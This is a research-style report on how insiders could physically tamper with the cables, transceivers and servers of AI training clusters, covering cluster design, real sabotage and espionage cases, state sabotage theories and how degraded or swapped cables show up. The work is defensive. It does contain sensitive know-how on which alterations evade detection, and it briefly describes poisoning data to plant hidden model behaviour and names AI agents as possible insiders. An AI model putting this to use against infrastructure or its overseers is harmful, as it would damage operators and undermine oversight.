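# Insider Tampering with the Cables and Hardware of AI Training Clusters, and How It Can Be Detected

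## What is inside an AI training cluster, and who can touch it?

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together, often for weeks or months, to produce a single AI model. The arithmetic is done by accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Copper and optical cables connect the accelerators, which number in the hundreds of thousands at the biggest sites. Technicians, contractors and suppliers handle this equipment every day to build it, test it and replace broken parts.

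Tampering means an unauthorised physical change to the equipment, whatever its purpose. An insider is a person whose job gives them legitimate access: an employee, a contractor, an engineer from a vendor, or a technician who works for another tenant of the same building. Locks do little to stop people who are allowed in, so defence depends largely on detecting the change itself. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the policy institute IAPS that drew on 21 experts, found no security standard specific to AI data centres. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started work towards one. Its July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), calls insider threats a critical risk but covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort, although they matter a great deal for physical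 tampering.

### From chip to building

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack is a convenient example because the company has published its design in some detail. Each module holds two GPUs and one ordinary processor. Two modules go into a compute tray, which is a flat server, and eighteen of these trays slide into one rack, for 72 GPUs in all. Nine more trays hold switches, which pass data from one cable to another. NVIDIA says the complete system has 1.2 million parts.

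Eight racks make up a pod of 576 GPUs, which NVIDIA calls a "scalable unit". NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* explains how to join up to sixteen pods into a cluster of 9,216 GPUs, which takes 1,040 switches on the main network between racks. Some sites are at least ten times that size. Lockwood, drawing on Microsoft's disclosures, describes the company's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as having its GPUs in a two-storey hall, with network cables running through the floor between the storeys. Storage and ordinary processors are in a separate building, and the cooling plant is in a third. Some operators also train across several sites at once over long-distance fibre, which, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, exposes internal networks to public infrastructure.

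### The networks

The scale-up network joins accelerators within a server or rack and is by far the fastest. In the GB200 rack, each GPU has 18 links, one to every switch chip, and can move 1.8 terabytes per second over them. This lets the rack's 72 GPUs behave almost like one very large chip.

The scale-out network connects servers across racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet, the two common types of data-centre network. For a GB200, it carries 400 gigabits per second per GPU, one thirty-sixth of the scale-up speed. A storage network carries training data in and saved copies of the model out.

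The cluster also has two management networks. The in-band network carries user logins, job scheduling and other routine control traffic. The out-of-band network reaches the baseboard management controllers, small service computers on each motherboard that work independently of the main operating system. Administrators can use them to restart a machine, install firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware) and control how it boots, which are some of the most powerful controls in the cluster. In NVIDIA's design, the out-of-band network connects the management ports of every device, including the power strips in the racks. Its cables run at one gigabit per second, among the slowest in the building. NVIDIA sees no reason for an ordinary user ever to reach this network.

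*Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a set of slides on the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, shows separate connections for these networks on the compute tray. A cabling plan can therefore specify which cable belongs in each port.

### Copper, fibre and how much of each

A copper cable carries the electrical signal without converting it to light. It costs little and uses little power, but at scale-up speeds the signal fades within a few metres, so copper links at those speeds stay inside the rack. An optical cable carries light through glass fibre, which contains no electronics, and reaches much further, 50 to 100 metres for most of the modules that NVIDIA specifies for GB300 racks. Each end needs a transceiver, a plug-in module whose electronics convert electrical signals to light and back.

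One GB200 rack has over 5,000 copper cables for the scale-up network alone, in four cartridges at the back (NVIDIA, 2024). The analyst firm LightCounting gives the exact figure as 5,184, which works out to four cables for each link between a GPU and a switch chip. The two sources disagree about whether the cables contain chips, which an inspector would want to know. NVIDIA calls them active, which would mean they have signal-boosting chips inside, while LightCounting calls them passive, which would mean they are plain wire.

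NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists the parts for a large cluster with 576 of the company's B300 servers. Each server has eight GPUs, for a total of 4,608.

| What the cables serve | Number of cables |
|---|---|
| Scale-out network, servers to first layer of switches | 4,608 |
| Scale-out network, first layer of switches to second | 4,608 |
| Ethernet storage network | 2,272 |
| In-band management | 637 |
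| Out-of-band management (copper) | 3,290 |
| Total | 15,415 |

The list also includes an InfiniBand storage network with 1,160 cables, and the scale-out network needs more than 11,000 transceivers. NVIDIA calls these numbers representative, with the final ones to be set for each design. They come to a little over three cables per GPU. At that ratio, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have more than 300,000 cables, though a different layout could change this a lot. Operators' published figures for their largest sites tend to be less useful for counting cables. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* gives the amount of fibre as enough to wrap the planet four times. @Scale (2026) describes a project with hundreds of cables of 864 or 1,728 fibres each, and over 200,000 fibres along each path.

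Most of the cables in a group of eight GB300 racks arrive as part of a finished unit, so no technician on site plugs them in one by one. The cartridges in those racks hold over 40,000 copper cables. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists about 3,200 fibre cables and 568 copper management cables for the same racks, and technicians plug these in by hand.

Newer designs go further in this direction. A GB200 or GB300 tray has 50 or 60 cables inside it, while a Vera Rubin tray has two, according to Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn’t need cables* (July 2026). A circuit board across the middle of the tray, which NVIDIA calls a midplane, replaces the rest. An NVIDIA executive told the magazine that assembly now takes five minutes instead of two to three hours, and that a new team gets it right the first time 95% of the time, compared with about 20% in the early days of the older tray. The Vera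 Rubin rack still has 5,000 copper cables in its scale-up network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab*. NVIDIA's planned Kyber rack would replace those cables with a midplane too, ServeTheHome reports. NVIDIA's newest Ethernet switches have the optical conversion built in ("co-packaged optics"), so the switch end of a link no longer needs a plug-in transceiver.

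This probably both helps and hurts defenders. A technician has fewer connections to open and fewer excuses to open them. But the wiring is now inside a circuit board, where nobody on site can trace it by eye, and the operator depends more on the factory that made the board.

### Why one accelerator can hold up all the others

Large clusters mostly train synchronously, which means that all the accelerators take each step together. In the simplest arrangement each of *N* accelerators holds a copy of the model's weights *w*, the numbers that training adjusts. Accelerator *i* takes its own share of the training data and computes a gradient *g<sub>i</sub>*, a list with one entry per weight that gives how steeply the model's error rises as that weight increases. Training then moves each weight the opposite way, so that the error shrinks. The network then averages the gradients, an operation known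 as all-reduce:

*g* = (*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *g<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

Every accelerator makes the same update, *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small step size, so all copies are identical when the next step begins. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers also split the model. One common way of splitting it requires the accelerators to exchange results at every layer of the model, which is why the scale-up links need to be so fast.

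No accelerator can start the next step until the average is ready, and the average needs everybody's share. If *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time accelerator *i* takes, a step lasts roughly

max(*t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t<sub>N</sub>*) + time on the network.

Suppose 10,000 accelerators each need one second to finish a training step, except for one that needs 1.2 seconds. The others have to wait for it, so one slow chip or bad cable costs the cluster about 2,000 accelerator-seconds of work. Losing a machine entirely is worse. Guo and Tomlinson write that a single failure can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. They also say that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a halt by itself is not evidence of tampering.

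Wrong values spread the same way delays do. If one accelerator contributes a faulty gradient and the fault goes undetected, it enters the average, which is then used to update every copy of the model.

Operators usually protect against failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and whatever else the software needs to resume. After a failure, they restart from the latest one. With hourly checkpoints, a failure at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. With 10,000 accelerators, that half hour is 5,000 accelerator-hours. Guo and Tomlinson describe a method that repeats less work, in which the surviving machines recompute only the missing pieces of the step. Checkpoints help much less against a wrong result that raises no error, because the software saves damaged weights just as it saves good ones. To recover, the operator would need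 to know when the damage began and still have a checkpoint from before then.

### Who handles a component

Many companies handle a component before it is used. NVIDIA says its NVL72 systems come out of more than 150 factories and involve 200 partner companies. According to Fast Company, NVIDIA shipped parts for the GB200 and GB300 trays to contractors and to partners such as Dell, and each expansion of production meant new teams had to learn the wiring. IAPS lists tampering with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation among the neglected methods of attack, and considers it a concern partly because responsibility for defence is spread over several vendors.

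Freight carriers, customs officers and warehouse staff also handle the equipment during shipping, but they rarely have a reason to open it. At the construction site, electricians, fibre crews and rack installers lay the cables and make the first connections. Many of them work for subcontractors and leave when the building is finished.

Acceptance is the handover from builder to operator. Engineers from the operator and the vendor power up the racks, install firmware, check the links against the cabling plan and run test jobs. Their measurements become the baseline for normal behaviour, so any earlier alteration that the tests miss becomes part of that baseline.

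Once the cluster is running, fewer people need to touch it. Administrators work mostly remotely and may never handle a cable, while the floor technicians who do often don't know what the cluster is training. Repairs still bring people to the racks. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin's tray design makes servicing up to 18 times faster, but a tray still has to go offline for maintenance. A faulty part may go back to a vendor, and its replacement has also passed through factories and warehouses, so the operator has to keep inspecting hardware after the initial acceptance checks. A vendor's engineer may also bring tools and parts that the operator's staff can't easily assess.

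In a colocation building, several companies rent racks and share power, cooling and network connections. The landlord's staff look after the hall, and each tenant's technicians work on that tenant's racks, which may stand inches from a competitor's. According to an article excerpted on the aggregator Drudge Retort, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity, and servers are constantly being swapped, often by local contractors on short engagements. The gap between the two figures suggests that giant single-company sites mostly don't use colocation, though smaller clusters may.

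Guo and Tomlinson list employees, contractors and administrators as possible insiders, along with AI agents because of their recent advances and autonomy. Making a physical change still requires a person, or a machine that can do the same manual work.

### Theft and sabotage

Security engineers usually group harms by which of three goals they defeat. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people who should have it. Integrity means that data, computations and equipment stay correct and free of unauthorised changes. Availability means that the system works when its owner needs it.

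Theft is an attack on confidentiality. A thief in a training cluster usually wants the finished weights and would prefer to leave everything else working perfectly. Sabotage is tampering, or any other action, intended to stop, slow or corrupt the work. Stopping or slowing a run attacks availability, while corrupting it attacks integrity. The categories overlap a little in practice, since a hidden component added to steal data already breaches the equipment's integrity and may accidentally slow a link.

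Stolen weights have to leave the building, and IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because frontier models run to terabytes, which is too much to memorise and hard to move unnoticed. An operator can therefore monitor and limit outgoing data. Sabotage, such as slowing a link or corrupting a gradient, does its damage inside the cluster without sending anything out, so monitoring outgoing traffic would not detect it.

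## Has this happened, and how likely is it?

As of late 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an insider sabotaging an AI training run through its cables or hardware. There are many warnings that it could happen. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reported that an adversary who compromised any one piece of an AI system's hardware could change the model's weights. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, gives an estimate of over $100 million worth of equipment stolen since June, but people who steal parts to sell have little reason to sabotage anything.

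The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. Before a case becomes public, somebody has to notice the fault, recognise it as deliberate and then disclose it. Suppose that attackers make *N* attempts on average over some period, that defenders recognise a fraction *d* of them, and that they disclose a fraction *q* of those. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no public case at all is

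*e*<sup>−*Ndq*</sup>

which only falls below 5% once *Ndq* reaches about 3. If defenders recognised half of all attacks and disclosed a fifth of those, it would take an average of 30 attacks before an empty public record became that surprising. These fractions are invented, because nobody has measured them, but both are probably low. Hardware in large clusters fails all the time for innocent reasons, and a company that finds a saboteur has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Of course, the true number of attacks could also be zero.

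### Sabotage by insiders

The closest case was at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had fired an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of altering the team's code. Rumours on Chinese social media had put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said those figures were seriously exaggerated and that its commercial projects were not affected.

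According to ByteDance, the intern carried out the sabotage in software, so he didn't need to touch a machine. Software sabotage is easier to attempt than hardware sabotage because anyone with the right login can do it from a desk. It is also easier to undo, because engineers can compare the code with an earlier version and restore that version. The case is still relevant to hardware in two ways. First, the accused was an intern, and press reports said his motive was a quarrel over how the team allocated computing resources, so a saboteur doesn't need seniority or the backing of a foreign government. Second, ByteDance confirmed the incident only after rumours had spread, which fits the guess that *q* is low.

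Public cases of insiders damaging cables by hand come from outside AI. In May 2023 the defence company BAE Systems said somebody appeared to have deliberately damaged cables on HMS Glasgow, a frigate it was building for the Royal Navy in Scotland. Newspapers reported that about 60 cables were damaged, and some linked the damage to a contractor's dispute over pay. BAE paused work on the ship to inspect all of it. TimesLIVE's *eThekwini sees red after employee caught sabotaging CCTV feed* (2024) describes a smaller case, in which a South African city caught one of its camera operators damaging newly upgraded cables between its servers and security cameras. Police arrested the operator.

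A cut cable is about the easiest form of tampering to notice. In a training cluster, the link would go dead, the monitoring software would report it, and a technician would replace the cable. To do lasting harm, a saboteur would need to leave the cable working badly, and there is no sign of that in either case. HMS Glasgow is more useful for showing what happens after tampering is found. Once BAE knew about some of the damage, it could no longer assume that the rest of the ship was sound and had to inspect it. The operator of a cluster with hundreds of thousands of cables would be in the same position after finding a single altered one.

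Some insiders try both software and hardware. Information Age's *Double trouble* describes twin brothers in the United States who lost their jobs at an IT contractor with government clients. The contractor cut off one brother's access while dismissing them but forgot the other's, and in the next 56 minutes the other brother deleted about 96 databases of government data and destroyed logs of what they had done. Years earlier, the brother whose access the contractor cut off had tried to install a device for capturing wireless traffic inside a wall at a State Department building, but he broke it in the attempt. One case can't establish a rule, but this one fits the common-sense view that software is the easier route for someone who already has a login.

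In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in one of the company's executive conference rooms. He planted it around 28 September, according to the Justice Department statement relayed in The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*. OpenAI's security team found it on 30 September in a sweep of the room, and the company says it also found signs that he meant to plant more. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reports that he was not authorised to enter the room, that cameras had recorded him near it on several days, and that the FBI found a similar recorder in a bag with his identity papers. According to a court filing described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he was in regular contact with a Saudi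 royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company.

These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The alleged purpose was to listen to conversations, and the device was in an office, far from any training hardware. But if the charge is true, an employee of a leading AI developer was willing to plant a physical device on its premises. The quick discovery offers only limited reassurance about data centres, because sweeping a hall with thousands of servers is a far bigger job than sweeping one conference room.

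### Hidden hardware in working equipment

Hidden hardware inside equipment that keeps working normally has a longer history, nearly all of it in espionage. In the best-documented case, the US National Security Agency (NSA) found in 1984 that the Soviet Union had bugged typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), a history Sharon Maneki wrote for the NSA, describes the operation, which the agency codenamed GUNMAN.

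After an ally warned that it had found bugs in its own embassy's equipment, the NSA replaced about eleven tons of electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow. It shipped the old machines to its headquarters in Maryland, where technicians X-rayed them for anything unusual. In July a technician noticed something odd in an electric typewriter and X-rayed the whole machine. The image showed electronics where an ordinary typewriter had none. The implants sensed small magnetic changes as the typing mechanism moved and sent the results out in short bursts of radio, from which a listener could work out the keystrokes. The agency eventually found 16 altered typewriters. The earliest implants dated from 1976, so some had escaped routine security inspections for years.

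Unlike insider sabotage, GUNMAN was meant to collect information, so the Soviet Union needed the typewriters to work perfectly. Its agents also probably altered them in transit, when no American was watching, so they needed no helper inside the embassy. The NSA's method of finding the implants is more applicable to training clusters. Searching for radio signals only works while a device is transmitting, and an operator can switch it off when inspectors arrive. An X-ray shows the extra material whether the device is on or off. But the NSA started searching only after a tip from an ally, and it could take the equipment away and examine it without time pressure. A company in the middle of a training run could hardly do the same.

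The United States has developed such tools too. In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published an internal NSA catalogue that listed surveillance tools, with prices, for the agency's own staff. It was about 50 pages long, most of it several years old by then, and included hardware implants for computers, servers and cables. The catalogue doesn't prove that anyone used a particular item, but another NSA document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, described staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, fitting implants and sending the equipment on to the customer. These were tools for spying, and there's no evidence that anyone used them against AI training.

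The most disputed case is also the one most like an attack on an AI cluster, because it concerns servers. In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek*'s *The Big Hack* that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to motherboards made for Supermicro, an American server company, at factories in China. The article said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and cited 17 unnamed people as confirming the tampering. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm, which tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

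Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards in the eight years since, although the story implied that there were many and gave the whole industry a reason to look. That counts heavily against the story. Such tampering isn't far-fetched, given what the Soviet Union and the NSA are known to have done, but Supermicro is not an established example of it.

### Claims about attacks on AI data centres

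Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion AI data centre out of action for more than six months. Their claim has been widely repeated.

Harris and Harris interviewed over 100 specialists for the report, but this claim rests on two estimates, each from one person, about a single data centre. They visited it in November 2024 with a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One of the operators estimated that a strike on a key component would cost under $20,000. The site's head of security guessed that recovery would take a year, or six months at least. The published version understandably blacks out the method and the component, so outsiders can't check either number. The long repair time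 is believable, since many critical data centre parts take years to arrive after they are ordered. Harris and Harris also report that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack.

Staff would notice this kind of attack immediately because it destroys something, so it is poor evidence about covert tampering with cables or servers. The report is vaguer about covert tampering. Harris and Harris write that national security professionals told them of ways to doctor components in the supply chain for surveillance or sabotage, but again black out the details. They are especially worried about baseboard management controllers, because a single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the chips for these controllers. They doubt that screening new hardware would stop an attacker who controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told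 them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from the mine to the final installation, which no AI company does or could do soon.

In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo also describes two incidents that the brothers say they heard about from national security officials and data centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a top US company's AI data centre. In the other, attackers targeted a specific component of a similar site and failed, but success would have shut the site down for months. If the second account is accurate, somebody has already tried to sabotage an AI data centre through one of its components. But it is hearsay, with no company, date, method or culprit given and no indication that an insider took part. OpenAI told Perrigo that separate claims in the report about OpenAI's own security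 appeared outdated.

Armed attacks from outside are better established than insider tampering. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls data centres increasingly valuable targets for physical attack, which is hard to dispute after March. But these attacks don't show that states will choose insiders and hidden faults, because a drone requires nobody on the inside and Iran had no need to hide its actions.

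### Would a state do it quietly?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would try to stop a rival from finishing a superintelligence, meaning an AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. They reason that a state that built one could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. The rivals' survival would be at stake either way. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

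Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that stopping a project is easier than protecting it. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and its owner would still have to worry about hackers, insiders and sabotage during construction. Every state should therefore expect its rivals to disable a project they find threatening. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they expect it to discourage anyone from racing for dominance.

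They set out a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and moves through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres and power plants to wider hostilities. Their examples of covert sabotage include degrading a training run and making GPUs fail more often. They say that "well-placed or extorted insiders" could tamper with model weights, training data or the factories that make AI chips. They don't list cables or installed servers, but the same reasoning would apply to them. They compare this kind of operation to Stuxnet, the malicious software that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010. They add that sabotage of training would be hard to recognise because training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a model might be disappointing without any tampering.

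In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney find that most of the conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable are missing or doubtful for AI. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI progress comes in small steps, so it is unclear which step should trigger a response. Rivals may not be able to see how far a project has got, and victims might not know who attacked them. An attack might fail because a company can rebuild or move its training to another site. A state considering sabotage also has to fear the victim's reaction, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

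A commenter defending the paper under their article concedes that nuclear deterrence is much more stable but says they overstate the difficulties. The commenter proposes a fairly clear line, the use of thousands of AI systems to do fully automated AI research, and argues that this would probably take months, leaving rivals enough time to notice and interfere.

Most of this argument is about deterrence, but covert hardware sabotage is poorly suited to deterrence because a threat only deters people who know about it. If a rival's engineers blame a hidden fault on bad luck, they won't learn that racing ahead is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that each side's readiness to act must be common knowledge. But a state might only want to slow its rival down, and then it helps that the sabotage is hard to trace. So even if Wildeford and Delaney are right that mutual sabotage won't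 keep the peace, states might still try it.

Doubt about whether an attack would succeed is more of a problem for a would-be saboteur. A hidden fault might slow a training run slightly, or the operator's ordinary maintenance might remove it within a week, and the saboteur's employers may have no good way to find out which. For that uncertain benefit, they would be risking an agent who has access to a valuable site and could otherwise go on stealing information. National security professionals who spoke to Harris and Harris described a scenario in which China waits until an American company is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, and only then deniably sabotages the company's further work. If they are right, years of theft without sabotage would be a poor guide to what happens near the end of a race.

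*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer should be ready for rather than forecasting attacks. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together engineers from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. Security Level 5 is the top of a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The adversary in the draft is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It also has a state's infrastructure and access that took decades to build. The adversary could attack through insiders, compromised suppliers or physical intrusion, as well as over the network.

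This is a standard to design against, and it does not estimate how often such operations occur. The task force plans for them now because buildings and chips take years to change. It wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, when some of them expect AI to do much of its own research. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. For an adversary on this scale, recruiting one technician would be a minor expense. Fear of discovery, or the lack of a good enough reason, is more likely than cost to hold it back.

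### How hardware compares with the other routes

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in the IAPS report *AI Integrity*, rank poisoned training data first among several ways of corrupting a model. An outsider can place malicious text on public websites and wait for a developer to collect it, which requires no access to the company. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, did something similar to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories. An outsider has little control over whether the poisoned text survives filtering. Insiders can do better by poisoning the private data that developers use in the later stages of training, since they can study the filters first.

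Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to the weights lower because they are easier to spot. For instance, adding random noise to the weights makes the model's error jump, which engineers can see by comparing it with saved checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about somebody swapping in a complete set of poisoned weights. Their report does not cover attacks that slow down the training infrastructure, so the ranking is not a low rating for hardware sabotage. They call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an AI arms race between the United States and China.

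They rate states as the most likely attackers on a model's integrity and insiders as moderately likely, but note that the two overlap when a state recruits an employee. IAPS names China and Russia as states that may want to sabotage AI data centres. Banerjee and Aarne still consider sabotage unlikely at present levels of AI capability, because when they wrote, the two powers were not in an urgent race to human-level AI and weapons development did not yet depend on AI. Both conditions could change quickly, and they expect that AI may become central to weapons in the near future.

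The table compares the main routes. The entries for hardware are judgements, since there are no confirmed cases from which to measure anything.

| Route | Access needed | Risk of exposure | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public training data | None | Low | Until the developer finds the data and retrains |
| Poisoning private training data | Login to the data systems | Moderate | Until the developer finds the data and retrains |
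| Changing the weights | Login to the training systems | High for crude changes | Until engineers restore a checkpoint |
| Changing the training code | Login to the code | Moderate, because changes usually leave a record | Until engineers restore the code and repeat the affected work |
| Altering installed cables or servers | Physical presence at the equipment | High for the person where access records are good, unknown for the alteration | Until somebody replaces the part |
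| Altering parts before delivery | A job at a supplier or shipper | Low for the person, unknown for the alteration | Until somebody replaces every affected part |
| Destroying a key part of the building | Varies | Staff notice the damage at once | Months, if spares are scarce |

On-site hardware tampering looks unattractive in most of these columns. Someone has to enter the room through doors that record who opened them, and usually past cameras. An article excerpted on Drudge Retort argues that a technician or tenant with regular access to a shared data centre could easily get past such safeguards. That may be true where supervision is lax, but even there the altered part remains as physical evidence. The insider also has more to lose than the state that recruited him. Banerjee and Aarne list prosecution for an insider, and diplomatic repercussions and possible sanctions for a state.

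Tampering with hardware gives an attacker a more lasting effect. If engineers reinstall the software and go back to an earlier checkpoint, the altered part will still be there when training resumes. If that part is slow, it will keep slowing the whole cluster. A supplier who alters parts before delivery could affect many machines at once, but would have much less control over where the parts ended up. Altering many parts also gives the defender more chances to find one.

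Nobody has turned these considerations into a credible probability. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories have modelled how states could degrade each other's AI, according to Help Net Security. They name poisoned data and compromised chip supply chains as possible methods, but left both out of their calculations and deferred them to later work.

For now, a saboteur with a choice would probably target data or software, and the ByteDance and DeepSeek cases suggest that some already do. That preference depends on how well developers defend their data and software. Thiergart and colleagues propose disconnecting the training network from the outside world and allowing only approved code to run near the weights. A developer that did this would be much harder to hack, so attackers would have more reason to recruit someone with physical access to the machines.

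## What forms can tampering with cables and hardware take?

A person with physical access to a training cluster, or to its parts before delivery, could tamper with it in many ways. These methods differ in their purpose, where the change is made, and when it happens in the equipment's life.

Tampering has five main purposes. A saboteur may want to stop the work, slow it down or corrupt its results. A spy may want to listen to signals inside the cluster, or to add a connection through which data can leave or commands can enter. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that intruders have traditionally wanted to gain privileges and copy data, but somebody attacking an AI system may be satisfied with making it slower or less accurate.

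An insider can tamper with a cable or transceiver, a circuit board, a chip, a management controller, or the power and cooling equipment, and the location limits what the tampering can achieve. Networks attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, to each packet of data, and the receiver discards the packet if the number doesn't match. A damaged cable can therefore stop or slow traffic but will very rarely change a result. To corrupt results without raising an error, an insider has to alter data where no such check covers it, usually inside a server or a chip. An insider can eavesdrop almost anywhere data travels unencrypted.

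Thiergart and colleagues divide the hardware's life into stages using a list from the US standards institute NIST, which runs from research and design through manufacture, purchase, delivery and installation to operation and disposal. The stage at which tampering happens largely determines who could be responsible. For example, a floor technician can't add circuitry to the inside of a finished chip, and a chip designer doesn't decide which cable goes where.

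Researchers have built working devices for tampering with memory and simulated altered chips in detail, but there is much less evidence on cables. IAPS bases its warning about cables, cooling and power systems on expert judgement and reports no experiment. Companies also tend to keep their methods secret, which *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) gives as one reason for the shortage of academic work on detecting tampering. The cable examples below therefore come from accidents, espionage and proposals for checking compliance with international treaties.

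### Damaged and degraded cables

A cut cable stops a link, while a degraded cable keeps working but delivers a weak or distorted signal, so the receiver misreads some bits. Network equipment sends redundant data with each message so that the receiver can repair most of these errors. The sender has to resend any packet the receiver can't repair.

If a fraction *b* of bits is still wrong after the repairs and a packet contains *n* bits, the chance that the packet has to be sent again is

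1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *nb*

when *nb* is small. Suppose that a packet has 32,000 bits and that one bit in a billion is wrong. Then about one packet in 31,000 needs repeating. A link running at 400 gigabits per second carries 12.5 million such packets every second, so it would repeat about 400 of them. That would cost only 0.003% of the link's capacity if the sender repeated nothing else, and nobody would notice the delay. But a counter of repeated packets would show it immediately.

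A cable bad enough to delay a training run should stand out in the error counts, as long as someone checks them and knows what is normal for that link. Dirt, sharp bends and wear can also raise the counts, so high counts alone can't establish that someone tampered with the cable.

Anyone who works in the data hall could damage a cable, so this is the easiest class of tampering to attempt. The known cases, on a warship and in a city's camera network, involved cruder damage than leaving a link partly working.

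### Wrong or swapped connections

An undamaged cable in the wrong port can also cause trouble. Large networks spread traffic over many parallel paths, and a misplaced cable removes one of them or sends data over a longer route. If one of a switch's 32 links to the next layer leads to the wrong place, the switch may lose about 3% of its capacity in that direction. The loss matters only when the network is busy, which in synchronous training is whenever the accelerators exchange gradients. A more serious swap could deliberately join two networks that the operator means to keep apart, such as the management network and one that ordinary users can reach.

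Innocent wiring mistakes are very common, as the early assembly of NVIDIA's GB200 trays showed, so a saboteur can easily claim that a deliberate swap was an accident. Operators have good reason to check for these mistakes even if they don't suspect sabotage, and the same checks will find deliberate swaps.

Moving a cable usually leaves a clear trace, because network devices can report which device is at the other end of each link, and software can compare those reports with the cabling plan. The move itself takes only a moment at the rack. To hide it from this comparison, the person would also have to alter the plan or what the devices report, which takes a login that most floor technicians don't need.

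### Substituted cables and transceivers

Tampering can also leave the connection correct but replace the part the operator bought with a substitute. The substitute could be of poor quality, so that it fails early or slows the link, or it could contain extra electronics for eavesdropping.

The risk depends on what the genuine part contains. Any chip inside a plain copper cable is suspicious. Active cables and transceivers already contain electronics, so an inspector has to decide whether they are the right ones, which is harder than noticing that they are there. Copying the light in an optical fibre takes no electronics. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses passive splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two paths, so that one party can check exactly what another is sending. A spy could use a splitter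 to listen in, but this would leave a trace because less light would reach the far end.

Encryption limits what an eavesdropper can learn. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 GPUs leave traffic on NVLink, the company's scale-up network, unprotected even in confidential mode. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt that traffic (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Cankaya and colleagues note that unencrypted traffic is not unusual on other networks inside data centres. Encryption does not protect against a substituted part that is only meant to fail.

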